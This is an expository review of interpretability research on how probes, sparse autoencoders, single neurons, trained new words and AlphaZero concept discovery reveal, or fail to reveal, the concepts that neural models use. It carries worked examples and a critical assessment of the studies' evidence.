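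A German court that hears a trade-secret case has to ask whether the company took appropriate steps to protect its information. A model that predicts such decisions without considering those steps is defective even if it is usually right, because it will fail when the case depends on them. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021) shows how easily high accuracy on ordinary cases can hide this kind of defect. Neural networks trained on three legal domains averaged around 99 percent on regular test cases. But special test sets, each built around one legal condition, showed that the networks had failed to learn some of the conditions. Presumably most ordinary cases could be decided without them. The finding confirmed a result Bench-Capon published in 1993.

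Language models may have similar gaps. In *Archimedes-AUEB at SemEval-2024 Task 5* (2024), two legal experts read a Llama 2 model's explanations for 16 correct answers about civil procedure, and eight of the explanations did not match the experts' analysis. This is weaker evidence because a model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer.

In other cases, a missing concept is only a difference from the theory, not a defect in the model. Othello-GPT can find legal moves without a simple direction for black and white. Ordinary moral judgment doesn't obviously require the individualizing/binding grouping either, which was missing from most of the countries Atari and colleagues surveyed.

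To decide between the two readings, a researcher can look for cases in which the concept alone determines the right answer. If the model fails on them, the absence of the concept is a defect for that task. If it succeeds, it must be making the distinction in some form, and the negative result shows only that the probe tested for a different one. If the task contains no such cases, the model can do without the concept. The networks with 99 percent accuracy show the risk of concluding this too early, since such cases may just be rare in the test data.

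People in different traditions will also disagree about which answers are right. If a model sorts disputes by CATO's factors and ignores the conditions in the German statute, a German lawyer would consider that a defect, but an American lawyer might never notice it.

### Wording for a null result

Hai and Li recommend calling a test "underpowered" if it would probably have missed the signal, instead of reporting that the model is free of bias. This idea extends to a scale, where X stands for the concept.

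| Evidence | What a researcher could write |
|---|---|
| There was no positive control, or it failed | This test cannot show whether the model distinguishes X. |
| The control passed, but the test would often miss a signal of the relevant strength | We did not detect X. The test was underpowered for signals weaker than this. |
| The test finds a planted signal of a stated strength at least 95 percent of the time | We found no linear signal for X of this strength in these layers, on this material. |
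| Other probes, labels and material also give nulls, and the model's output doesn't change when only X changes | The model probably does not distinguish X on inputs like these. |
| The activations are identical whenever only X changes | The model cannot distinguish X on these inputs. |

Sion's preregistered result belongs in the first row, and the final result belongs in the second. The filial piety result also starts in the first row. Planting a signal would move it to the second, and if the relevant strength corresponds to an AUC of about 0.61, testing on about 300 texts instead of 100 could move it to the third. To move it to the fourth, the researcher would have to ask the model about pairs of situations that differ only in whether the person owed a duty is a parent, and find that the model's answers stay the same.

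## Finding a model's own categories without human labels

Othello-GPT sorts discs by owner, which researchers found only because someone thought to try the labels "mine" and "yours". In a richer subject, such guesses may never match the model's categories, so some researchers derive categories from the model's activations and compare them with human ones afterwards. Plain clustering does this, but it follows whatever varies most in the activations, and clusters of moral sentences hardly matched the moral foundations. Latent subclass learning uses a single yes-or-no question to narrow the search. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead learn thousands of features at once.

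### A probe that has to invent subclasses

Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, gave a probe yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a noun phrase names an entity (a person, a place, a date and so on). An ordinary linear probe computes one score for this. Theirs computes N scores, one for each of N unlabeled subclasses of "yes", and combines them:

P(yes | x) = sigmoid(log Σ exp(Wᵢ·x)), with i running from 1 to N

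Here x is the activation and Wᵢ holds the weights for subclass i. The probability of "yes" is sigmoid(log S), which equals S / (1 + S), where S is the sum of the exponentials of the scores. If N is 3 and the scores are 2, 0 and −1, the exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 0.37. They add up to 8.76, so the probability of "yes" is 8.76/9.76, or 0.90. Dividing each exponential by 8.76 gives the probabilities of the three subclasses: 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. One high score is enough for a "yes", so one subclass can respond to people and another to dates, even though the training labels don't distinguish them.

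The formula alone doesn't make the probe use more than one subclass. Michael and colleagues therefore added two terms based on entropy, H, which is zero when one subclass has all the probability and log N when all N are equally likely. Writing C(x) for the subclass probabilities of input x, the terms are

batch term = log N − H(average of C(x))

instance term = average of H(C(x))

and training minimizes

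yes-or-no error + α × batch term + β × instance term

The batch term is small when the inputs as a whole are spread evenly over the subclasses, and the instance term is small when each input clearly belongs to one subclass. With two subclasses and a batch of two people and two dates, the terms come out as follows.

| Assignment | Batch term | Instance term |
|---|---|---|
| All four phrases in subclass 1 | 0.69 | 0 |
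| Every phrase half in each subclass | 0 | 0.69 |
| People in subclass 1, dates in subclass 2 | 0 | 0 |
| One person and one date in each subclass | 0 | 0 |

The terms are as low for the senseless split in the last row as for the sensible one above it. The preference for the sensible split comes from the activations. Over thousands of phrases, a simple probe can be confident about nearly all of them only if it draws its boundaries between groups that are already separated in the activations.

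The method needed both terms on BERT with N set to 32. In this table, the effective number of subclasses is the exponential of their entropy, which equals N when all N are the same size. The third column gives the number of subclasses over which the probe spread its probability for a typical phrase.

| Training | Effective number of subclasses | Torn between | Yes-or-no accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
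| Neither term | 2.9 | 1.5 | 0.96 |
| Batch term only | 4.8 | 31.2 | 0.96 |
| Instance term only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| Both terms | 7.0 | 1.1 | 0.88 |

Human annotators' labels for the same phrases have an effective number of 9.7. Making the subclasses clearer also makes the probe somewhat worse at its actual task.

### What ELMo and BERT separated

Michael and colleagues scored how closely the subclasses matched the human labels. For each phrase, the score combines the fraction of phrases in its subclass that share its label and the fraction of phrases with its label that are in its subclass. A perfect match scores 1.

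| Human label | BERT | ELMo |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Percentage | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Organization | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Person | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Event | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Law | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Language | 0.01 | 0.01 |

ELMo's activations gave a clear subclass for persons. BERT's grouped people with nationalities and with places such as countries and cities, but kept dates separate. The annotators had separated cardinal numbers ("three") from ordinals ("third"), but both models grouped ordinals with cardinals up to about seven and kept larger cardinals separate. This could reflect a sense of quantity or spelling, since English writers tend to spell out small numbers and ordinals and use figures for larger numbers.

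BERT may still be able to tell people from countries, even though one of its subclasses mixes them. A probe trained on the full set of labels scored 0.87 overall on BERT, compared with 0.48 for the best version of latent subclass learning, so the activations contain far more information about entity types than the subclasses show. Michael and colleagues suggest that persons may stand out less because BERT splits rare words, including many names, into pieces.

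Michael and colleagues describe their test as high in specificity and low in power. Finding a human category that nobody supplied is much better evidence than a successful ordinary probe, but a category that fails to turn up may still be there. Rare categories are especially easy to miss, because the batch term gives little reward for separating them. If a subclass holds 20 percent of the inputs, splitting it in half raises the entropy by 0.14, while splitting off from it a group that makes up 1 percent of all inputs raises the entropy by only 0.04. They attribute the low scores for events, laws and languages to the world knowledge these categories require, but the categories' rarity may also have contributed.

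Human categories also influenced the search in two ways. The yes-or-no question came from an annotation project that had decided what counts as an entity. In preliminary experiments, Michael and colleagues also chose the settings, including α and β, that gave the best match with the human labels. Some of the agreement may therefore come from tuning, but it is harder for tuning to explain the departures from the labels, such as the split between small and large numbers.

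The method found the most new structure in semantic roles, the parts that phrases play in an event. The human scheme, PropBank, had an effective number of 8.7 roles in this data, compared with 18.7 subclasses for BERT and 22.4 for ELMo. The subclasses divided PropBank's main numbered roles the most, which makes sense because the meaning of a numbered role depends on the verb. Other theories of roles make finer distinctions here. A researcher could train one probe and score its subclasses against several theories, instead of training a probe for each theory and worrying about whether the probes are comparable.

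A researcher could do the same for law, for example by asking whether a passage helps the company that claims a trade secret, then comparing the subclasses with both CATO's 13 factors for the plaintiff and the conditions in the German statute. The passages would have to vary in industry and wording independently of the legal facts. Otherwise the probe could satisfy both entropy terms by sorting passages into recipes, software and customer lists.

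### A dictionary for a music generator

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require labels or even yes-or-no questions. In *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) applied SAEs to MusicGen, one of the generators that Wei and colleagues had probed for Western music theory. They ran about 160,000 clips, most around ten seconds long, through the large and small versions of the model without text prompts, and recorded activations at five layers of each.

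Their SAEs are k-sparse, which means they keep the k largest entries of z for each activation and set the rest to zero, instead of penalizing the sizes of the entries as in the formula with λ. The researchers set k to 32 or 100 and made the dictionary 4 or 32 times as long as the activation. They had 40 dictionaries, from two models, five layers and four combinations of settings. Going by these sizes, the dictionaries contained about 1.1 million features in total.

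They then discarded every feature that was active in fewer than 1 percent or more than 25 percent of a set of validation clips. This left 4,697 features, about one in 235. About half of them (2,344) came from a single dictionary, at layer 2 of the large model, and nine of the 40 dictionaries had none left. The total depends heavily on the settings, and several dictionaries can contain the same concept, so it isn't a count of MusicGen's concepts.

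Some of the surviving features correspond to familiar categories. One responds to taiko and other low drums, one to baroque harpsichord, one to rock guitar solos, and one to hardstyle, a kind of techno. Others are coherent but have no textbook name:

- synthetic beeps and glitches
- a single instrument holding a single note
- bell-like sounds that waver or beat
- sentimental pop piano with the rigid timing of a computer-controlled keyboard

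None of these eight is a chord, a scale or an interval, and SynTheory has no labels for them. Most concern timbre, texture or production. This is some evidence that a list of concepts from Western theory misses much of what MusicGen's activations distinguish. The model may still have features for harmony, since the researchers picked the eight only as examples. They also discarded any feature active in more than a quarter of the clips, and a feature for minor chords might well be that common in a corpus of finished recordings.

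### Labeling the features and steering with them

Labelling one SAE by hand could take 18 hours of listening, so Singh, Cherep and Maes automated the work. For each feature, they selected the ten clips with the highest average activation. They gave all ten together to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which generated names for what the clips had in common. Separately, ready-made classifiers from the audio library Essentia tagged the clips by genre, mood and instrument. CLAP, the model that links sounds to text, then scored how well each label fitted the audio.

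To check the labels, 80 people each judged ten features. For each feature, they heard three clips, picked the best of the labels on offer and rated their confidence in it. Confidence averaged 3.96 out of 5 for the Essentia tags, which come from a fixed list, and 3.19 for Gemini's labels. The gap may reflect Gemini's mistakes, or just that "piano" is easier to be sure about than a longer description. The ratings also don't show that a feature responds to what its label describes. If all three clips contain a piano, "piano" is a correct description even if the feature responds to the reverb. To test that, listeners would also have to hear piano clips that don't activate the feature.

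To test steering, the researchers had MusicGen generate music for the prompt "Simple melody" while they added a feature's direction to its activations, at the greatest strength the feature reached in its top clips. They then used CLAP to measure whether the music became more similar to those clips. It did for 268 of the 1,071 features, with rates from 15 to 35 percent depending on the dictionary.

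The researchers take this to show that a good share of the features causally influence the music. But a random direction, which they didn't test here, might increase the similarity about half the time, so 25 percent is low. Perhaps full-strength steering often damages the music and makes it less similar to any normal recording.

The listening test did include random directions. Ten people each heard ten sets of clips and chose which of three versions best matched a clip that represented the feature. They chose the steered version 66 times out of 100, and the unsteered version and the one steered in a random direction 17 times each. Guessing would give about 33 for each. However, all the features came from the 50 that had responded best to steering, while the random directions had not been selected this way. The result supports the researchers' modest claim that some features can steer the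 music audibly, but it is little evidence about the other thousand features.

### Where human choices come back in

The method finds features without labels, but people choose the corpus and the rules for which features to keep. Suppose that 800 of the 160,000 clips, or 0.5 percent, are in rast, an Arabic and Turkish mode. A feature that responded only to rast would be active in at most 0.5 percent of clips, so the 1 percent rule would remove it. In a different corpus, the 25 percent limit might remove a feature for Turkish music. Turkish recordings made up 200 of the 650 hours, or 31 percent, on which Kanatas and colleagues trained CultureMERT, so a feature active throughout them would exceed that limit. Whether a feature counts as obscure, interesting or too common therefore depends on what else the researcher put in the corpus.

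An SAE may not learn a feature for a rare tradition at all, because it minimizes the average reconstruction error. If two features lower the error by the same amount whenever they are active, one active in 20 percent of the clips lowers the average 40 times as much as one active in 0.5 percent. Training therefore tends to produce features for common sounds and approximate rare sounds by combining those features.

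The Essentia classifiers can only assign labels from the lists they learned, so a feature for rast would get whichever genre and instruments came closest. Gemini could write any label, but its instructions gave examples such as hip-hop, salsa, cello and reverberation. Clip length also matters, because an ornament that lasts 0.2 seconds takes up only 2 percent of a ten-second clip. Any listener asked what ten such clips have in common is more likely to name the instrument than the ornament.

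Someone studying a particular tradition can change most of this. They could train the SAE on a corpus in which the tradition is well represented, set no minimum for how often a feature must be active, and have experts listen to the second or so around each feature's strongest activation instead of the whole clip. The result would still depend on the corpus, but the corpus would at least suit the question.

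### Known and unknown concepts

By 2025 SAEs had a mixed record. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that this is because SAEs do badly at detecting or steering with a concept the researcher already has, but do well at finding out which concept answers a question.

The bad results they cite come from two large evaluations. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and found that classifiers using an SAE's features did no better than classifiers using the activations directly. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts in a benchmark called AxBench. Ordinary probes and simple prompting detected the concepts better than SAEs did, and prompting and fine-tuning were better than SAEs at getting a model to include a concept in its answers.

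If researchers have labels for raga, an ordinary probe trained on the model's activations is a better tool for detecting it than a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE computes its features from the activations and reconstructs them imperfectly, so the features can't contain more information about a concept than the activations do, and will usually contain less.

But a probe can't produce a list of candidate concepts. In one of the successes Peng and colleagues describe, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, selected the features that best predicted how many readers responded, and had a language model describe them. This gave more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or direct prompting did. In another, Jack Lindsey and colleagues examined a language model at the end of a couplet's first line, which finished with "grab it". A feature for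 "rabbit", which few people would have thought to probe for at that point, was already active, and the model then ended the second line with that word.

Peng and colleagues also point out that errors do less harm in discovery than in detection. If a researcher uses a feature to form the hypothesis that headlines about protest attract readers, they can then label the headlines for protest directly and test the hypothesis without the feature. An unreliable feature therefore wastes some effort in discovery, but it makes a detector give wrong answers.

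The two sets of results come from different tasks, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Movva led the headline study and co-wrote the position paper, which concedes that SAEs have had some success with known concepts too. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) is an example. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features of Google's Gemma 2 to tags, such as "baseball", that people had given their own posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, whereas AxBench had relied on feature labels written by language models. For several forums, steering with these features did about as well on AxBench's scale as the benchmark's reference for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little computing power, though still worse than prompting.

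Part of the improvement may come from an easier test. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best feature-tag pairs, up to 50 per forum. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench used one strength for all of them. Prompting scored higher with their tags too, perhaps because the tags are simpler than the old labels. Even so, the result suggests that some features failed earlier tests because they were mislabeled. A feature can change the output consistently and still look useless if its label describes something else.

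The word "unknown" can mislead when applied to concepts outside one's own tradition. Peng and colleagues use it for a concept the researcher couldn't have specified in advance as the answer, and they say explicitly that it may be familiar once found. "Rabbit" is unknown in this sense. The successes they list are therefore evidence that SAEs can pick a useful concept out of a vast number of familiar ones. They are weaker evidence that SAEs can find a category for which nobody has a word, because the direct check is to label the data for the concept, and people can't do that until they have learned to recognize it.

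### Different runs, different dictionaries

Most of the SAE work above assumes that we can learn something about a model from its SAE features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights. With a dictionary of about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, SAEs trained from different seeds shared only 30 percent of their features. The same problem appeared in three language models and with several types of SAE. It was worse for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active, than for SAEs that use the older penalty on activation size. The MusicGen dictionaries are TopK SAEs.

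An earlier post by EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, reported that the overlap was about 53 percent in another experiment and shrank as the dictionary grew. Many features that appeared in only one dictionary were still interpretable, so the fact that a feature is easy to name doesn't show that it would appear in another dictionary. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break up the activations rather than the list of features the model "truly" uses.

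A small example shows how two dictionaries can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a music model places the twelve notes at equal distances around a circle, and an SAE has three features, only one of which can be active at a time. One run might put its directions at C, E and G sharp, with each covering the notes nearest to it. Another might put them at D, F sharp and A sharp. Rotating the first dictionary by two notes gives the second, so both reconstruct the notes equally well, but the cosine between a feature in one and the closest feature in the other is only 0.5. A researcher who named the features would report a "C-like" category from the first run and a "D-like" one from the second, even though the model's own structure is the circle and both dictionaries lie in its plane.

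Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found something like this in real models. They estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart when the SAE was trained again. Individual unstable features did not recur from run to run, but the regions of activation space they occupied together did. The stable features were mostly responsible for reconstructing the activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones contributed little and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. The researchers also pooled the distinct features from several runs to build more stable SAEs, without reducing how much of the variation the SAEs explained.

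This answers the objection well for common concepts but less well for rare ones, because a feature's contribution is averaged over the whole corpus. A feature for rast might matter a great deal in half a percent of the clips and still barely affect the average. If features for small traditions tend to be unstable because they formed from few examples, keeping only the stable features would leave these already underrepresented traditions with even fewer features.

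Stability has to be checked separately from performance. The full title of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states that functional behavior doesn't guarantee reproducible features, and both dictionaries in the circle example perform identically. A plausible label also doesn't show that the model learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists SAEs among the methods that can give convincing explanations of networks with random weights. Low drums already sound similar, so an SAE trained on an untrained copy of MusicGen might also produce a feature for taiko.

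Singh, Cherep and Maes have some evidence that features are stable across SAE settings, but none across seeds. A feature for distorted rock appeared in three differently configured SAEs at the same layer, and one for string orchestra appeared in two, judging by the overlap in their top ten clips. Most pairs of features shared few clips or none. The paper's examples of recurring features all have ordinary names and don't include the wavering bells or the sentimental piano. Before treating either as a category of MusicGen's own, a researcher should train the SAE with several seeds, check whether the feature recurs, and repeat the search on a copy of the model with random weights.

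### Back to single neurons

Another approach is to study the model's neurons directly, without a dictionary. A neuron here is one hidden unit of a layer's MLP. Whenever it is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the activation that the layers pass along. Neurons are part of the model, so two researchers who study the same model study the same units, whatever random seeds they use. Most researchers gave up on neurons because a single one seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars in one image model.

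Several papers from 2026 argue that researchers gave up on individual neurons too soon. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that MLP neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, October) goes further. It counts a neuron's positive and negative directions as separate "poles" and estimates, from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, that about 90 percent of poles have one main job. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

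Cammarata thinks neurons often seem to mix unrelated things because what they detect expands during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Someone who saw only the end result might miss the connection. Cammarata also compared image models of different sizes and found that smaller networks have coarser concepts rather than unrelated ones packed together. For example, a smaller network has a single neuron for cars where a larger one has neurons for many kinds of car.

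The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests whether short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model are accurate. A judge model given only a description could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. However, the non-activating passages were random text, which is easy to tell apart from text that activates the neuron. A description such as "Turkish music" might therefore pass the test even for a neuron that responds only to rast. Tigges and colleagues also agree that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

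*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November, looks at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B seems, from its inputs, to combine religion and computer security, but it adds the name "John" in both contexts, for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. An automatic description of the inputs doesn't mention "John". The MusicGen labels also describe only the clips that activate a feature, so they could likewise miss a simple effect on the output.

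For known concepts, neurons have the same weakness as SAEs. In Part 2 of the Anthropic work, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons without training. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) questions how simple this picture is. It measures how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9 percent, the rise in an experiment by Tigges and colleagues. Larger models need more neurons but a smaller share of their total. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, while the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody can read that many neurons for each word, so the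 labeling still has to be automatic. The post doesn't test the 90 percent estimate, but inneratom-ai plans to do so next.

The choice of text matters for neurons as it does for SAEs. Shone and Dunlap mention earlier work in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the dataset, and *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a response to Cammarata and Tigges, is mainly about the choice of data. A neuron explained using English text could have a second role that only Turkish text would reveal. The neuron studies cover language and image models, so it is unclear whether MusicGen's neurons are as easy to interpret.

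Using neurons settles what the units are, but people still have to decide when two things count as one concept. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 percent figure depends on this, for example whether similar idioms in two languages are counted together. If a neuron were active for every part of filial piety, an auditor who thought in terms of Moral Foundations Theory might record three concepts, while a Confucian auditor would record one.

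## Naming and testing concepts that have no human word

Suppose every SAE a researcher trains on MusicGen has a feature for wavering, bell-like sounds. No textbook has a word for it, and an automatic label may describe the clips without capturing what the model responds to. The researcher could give the concept a new name and train the model to use it, or leave it unnamed and test whether anyone else can learn it from examples. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried the first approach with language models and the second with chess champions.

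### The case for new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and models divide up the world differently and need new words to talk about the differences. One of their examples is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit OpenAI found in 2017 whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. They argue that a new word for the unit would have made people less inclined to assume that it matched human ideas of sentiment. The same precaution would make sense for a direction labeled "fairness".

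The title of the paper by Hewitt and his co-authors is stronger than its argument. They assume that models have different concepts, and they grant that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept at sufficient length. They object that long descriptions are clumsy, as if we had no word for "house" and had to explain the idea every time. They mention the Dutch word *gezelligheid*, which has no English equivalent, but they explain it in one English phrase. So they make a good case that new words would be useful, but not that existing words can't describe models' concepts.

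Their method, with the last step added in a later paper, works like this:

1. Add a new token to the model's vocabulary. Like every token, it needs an embedding, the vector that the model looks up when the token appears in a text. The new embedding can start as a copy of an ordinary word's.
2. Freeze the rest of the model.
3. Collect questions that end with a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank. Pair each with one answer that shows the concept and one that doesn't.
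4. Adjust the embedding to make the first answer more probable, both in itself and relative to the second.
5. Ask the model what the word means.

Because nothing else changes, the model treats any prompt without the new word exactly as it did before.

Most of the words trained so far stand for concepts people can already name, such as "long" or "varied". One experiment instead tried to capture a concept without an existing word. The researchers had Google's Gemma model score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a new word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to answers written to be "extremely" the new word, and 3.2 to those written to be "extremely not" the new word. Asked for an extremely not-good tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused, saying that hazardous ingredients could cause harm. This fits the scores,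 since refusals were often among Gemma's lowest-rated answers, but people could have learned the same thing by reading the scores.

### Asking the model what the word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained seven words on a small Gemma model, each with 2,100 examples, and tested them on 100 new questions. They then asked the model for synonyms of each word and asked it twelve open questions about the word, such as what kind of answers it describes. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the replies to the twelve questions into one instruction.

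A model's account of a word may be pure invention, so the researchers devised a plug-in test. They replaced the trained word with the synonym or the instruction and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. The score is the share of the gap that a wording closes between the model's usual answers and the training examples:

(score with the wording − usual score) / (training score − usual score)

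For example, Gemma's answers averaged 787 words, while the short training answers averaged 90. Asking for a "precise" answer cut Gemma's average to 451, closing 48 percent of the gap.

| Concept | New word | Long instruction | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
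| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The instructions work well, but it isn't clear that they come from what the model learned about the word. Gemini's input included replies that the word had influenced. If those replies were short or full of flattery, Gemini could have described them as an outside observer would. The researchers suspect this happened with the word for using "like".

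At least some of the synonyms Gemma listed seem to describe where a word's embedding started and not what it learned. The researchers started the short-answer word's embedding at "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate", "identical" and "corresponding". They started the word for using "like" at "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone", none of which made much difference to the answers. Asking for an "accurate" answer also had an effect of its own, closing 27 percent of the gap for short answers. That is slightly more than the 25 percent that the first synonym on each concept's list closed on average.

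### The case of "lack"

In an informal experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the word they had trained to produce one-sentence answers, and one of them was "lack". When they added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65 percent of the way to one sentence. Asked for a lack answer on how to make tiramisu, Gemma listed the main ingredients in one-word sentences and ended with "Repeat." The request also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never seen the trained word. Its median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4.

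The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that has the same effect on models as the trained word, though to people the two seem unrelated. The plug-in test confirms that "lack" shortens answers. Not every odd word does this, since "record", another synonym Gemma offered for a one-sentence answer, left the average at 42.8.

Whether "lack" is a synonym is less certain. The trained word shortens answers to about two sentences, while "lack" shortens them to about sixteen. Gemma's full reply also included a false claim that the trained word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and its ten synonyms were mostly words for absence. With ten candidates, "lack" may have shortened answers by chance. The researchers could have checked this by testing all ten along with a few dozen random words.

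People might not find the word so strange either. Someone asked for "a lack answer" could well guess that it means an answer with something missing. The researchers didn't ask anyone, and guesses might differ between native English speakers and people who learned the language later. Gemini responds to the word in the same way, but this is weak evidence that machines share a vocabulary, since Google developed both models.

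### Fine-tuning, prompting and less familiar concepts

In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) compared new words with LoRA fine-tuning on the model Mistral 7B. They trained one word for answers under 50 words and another for answers suited to young children. Each word has 4,096 adjustable numbers, while the fine-tuning adjusted about 3.4 million.

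| Method | Gap closed, short answers | Gap closed, answers for children |
|---|---|---|
| New word | 95.5% | 69.2% |
| Fine-tuning | −16.5% | 60.3% |
| Instruction in plain English | 94.8% | 85.7% |

The negative figure comes from answers in which the fine-tuned model repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Fine-tuning closed 86.9 percent of the gap when measured by the median answer. Park and his co-authors used the same training settings for both methods and didn't look for the best ones for fine-tuning, so the comparison is probably unfair to it. The last row matters more here, because a plain instruction did about as well as the new word for short answers and clearly better for children's answers. A new word seems largely unnecessary for a concept that people can put into a sentence.

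A fairer test of the original idea needs a concept that people can't easily recognize. The follow-up by Hewitt and colleagues includes one, a new word for answers that are more probable under Gemini than a reference answer. We can define the word in English, but nobody could use that definition to sort answers. Prompts that asked for answers using the new word produced such answers 67 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for prompts that contained five examples instead.

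However, the researchers also trained a word for short answers, and using it produced high-probability answers 72 percent of the time. The high-probability word may therefore work mostly by making answers shorter. The researchers reject this explanation because requests for a high-probability answer with many numbers in it produced a short one only 4 percent of the time. But with those requests, the share of high-probability answers also fell to 24 percent. That is still higher than the 11 percent from examples, so the word may have a small effect besides shortening answers.

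A concept's embedding can be far from those of ordinary words even when a human word for the concept exists, so distance doesn't show that a concept has no word. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) provides an example. A token trained to make a model answer in French had "French" as its nearest neighbor, with a cosine of around 0.5. But a token trained to combine two instructions wasn't close to anything in the vocabulary, with cosines of about 0.1, although the word "and" describes what it does.

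New words may be more useful for bringing a tradition's concepts into a model. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains a new token on written definitions in which it replaces the concept's name. A researcher could do this with Confucian texts on filial piety instead of asking annotators to choose among care, authority and loyalty. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, also train the word so that the model can use it to name the behavior in a passage and can answer questions about the behavior, such as which of two passages shows more of it. Confucian scholars could use a word trained this way to check whether the model applies "filial piety" to the same new cases as they do.

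### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

Researchers can use chess to test a concept without naming it, because someone who has learned a useful concept should find better moves. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and became stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched it for concepts that human chess players don't have.

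AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves and replies. The search prefers some lines of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept behind a plan is a direction v in the network's activations, and that positions along the preferred line extend further in this direction than positions along a rejected one. For each plan, they looked for the v with the smallest ‖v‖₁ (the sum of the absolute sizes of its entries) such that

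v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t) at every step t

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations for the preferred and rejected lines. When a plan serves to prevent something, the inequality points the other way. (A vector of zeros satisfies the inequality as written, so a working program has to require some minimum difference, say 1.)

Suppose activations have three entries and both lines have two steps:

| Step | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
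|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 1, −1) |
| 2 | (4, 0, 2) | (2, 1, 1) | (2, −1, 1) |

The first entry is higher in the preferred line at both steps, while the other two are higher at one step and lower at the other. With a minimum difference of 1, the smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), which uses only the entry that consistently separates the lines. In practice, Schut and colleagues compared the preferred line with several rejected ones that branched off at different moves, so fewer directions fit by accident.

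The researchers started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one should score about 61 percent against the other. Any concept that explained the disagreement was presumably learned late in training, and so was less likely to be elementary.

### Two filters

The researchers first filtered the directions for teachability. For each direction, they collected prototypes, which are positions where the same inequalities hold. They then looked for a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20 percent of the prototypes. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some prototypes and tested it on others. This stage, including the search for a suitable student, eliminated 97.6 percent of the directions.

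Student networks trained on prototypes did better on new prototypes than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. But they also did better on random positions, so the prototypes seem to be useful chess training in general, and some of the gain may have nothing to do with a particular concept. The students were earlier versions of AlphaZero, the teacher, so they may already have contained most of what they needed. A network with a different design would be a harder test.

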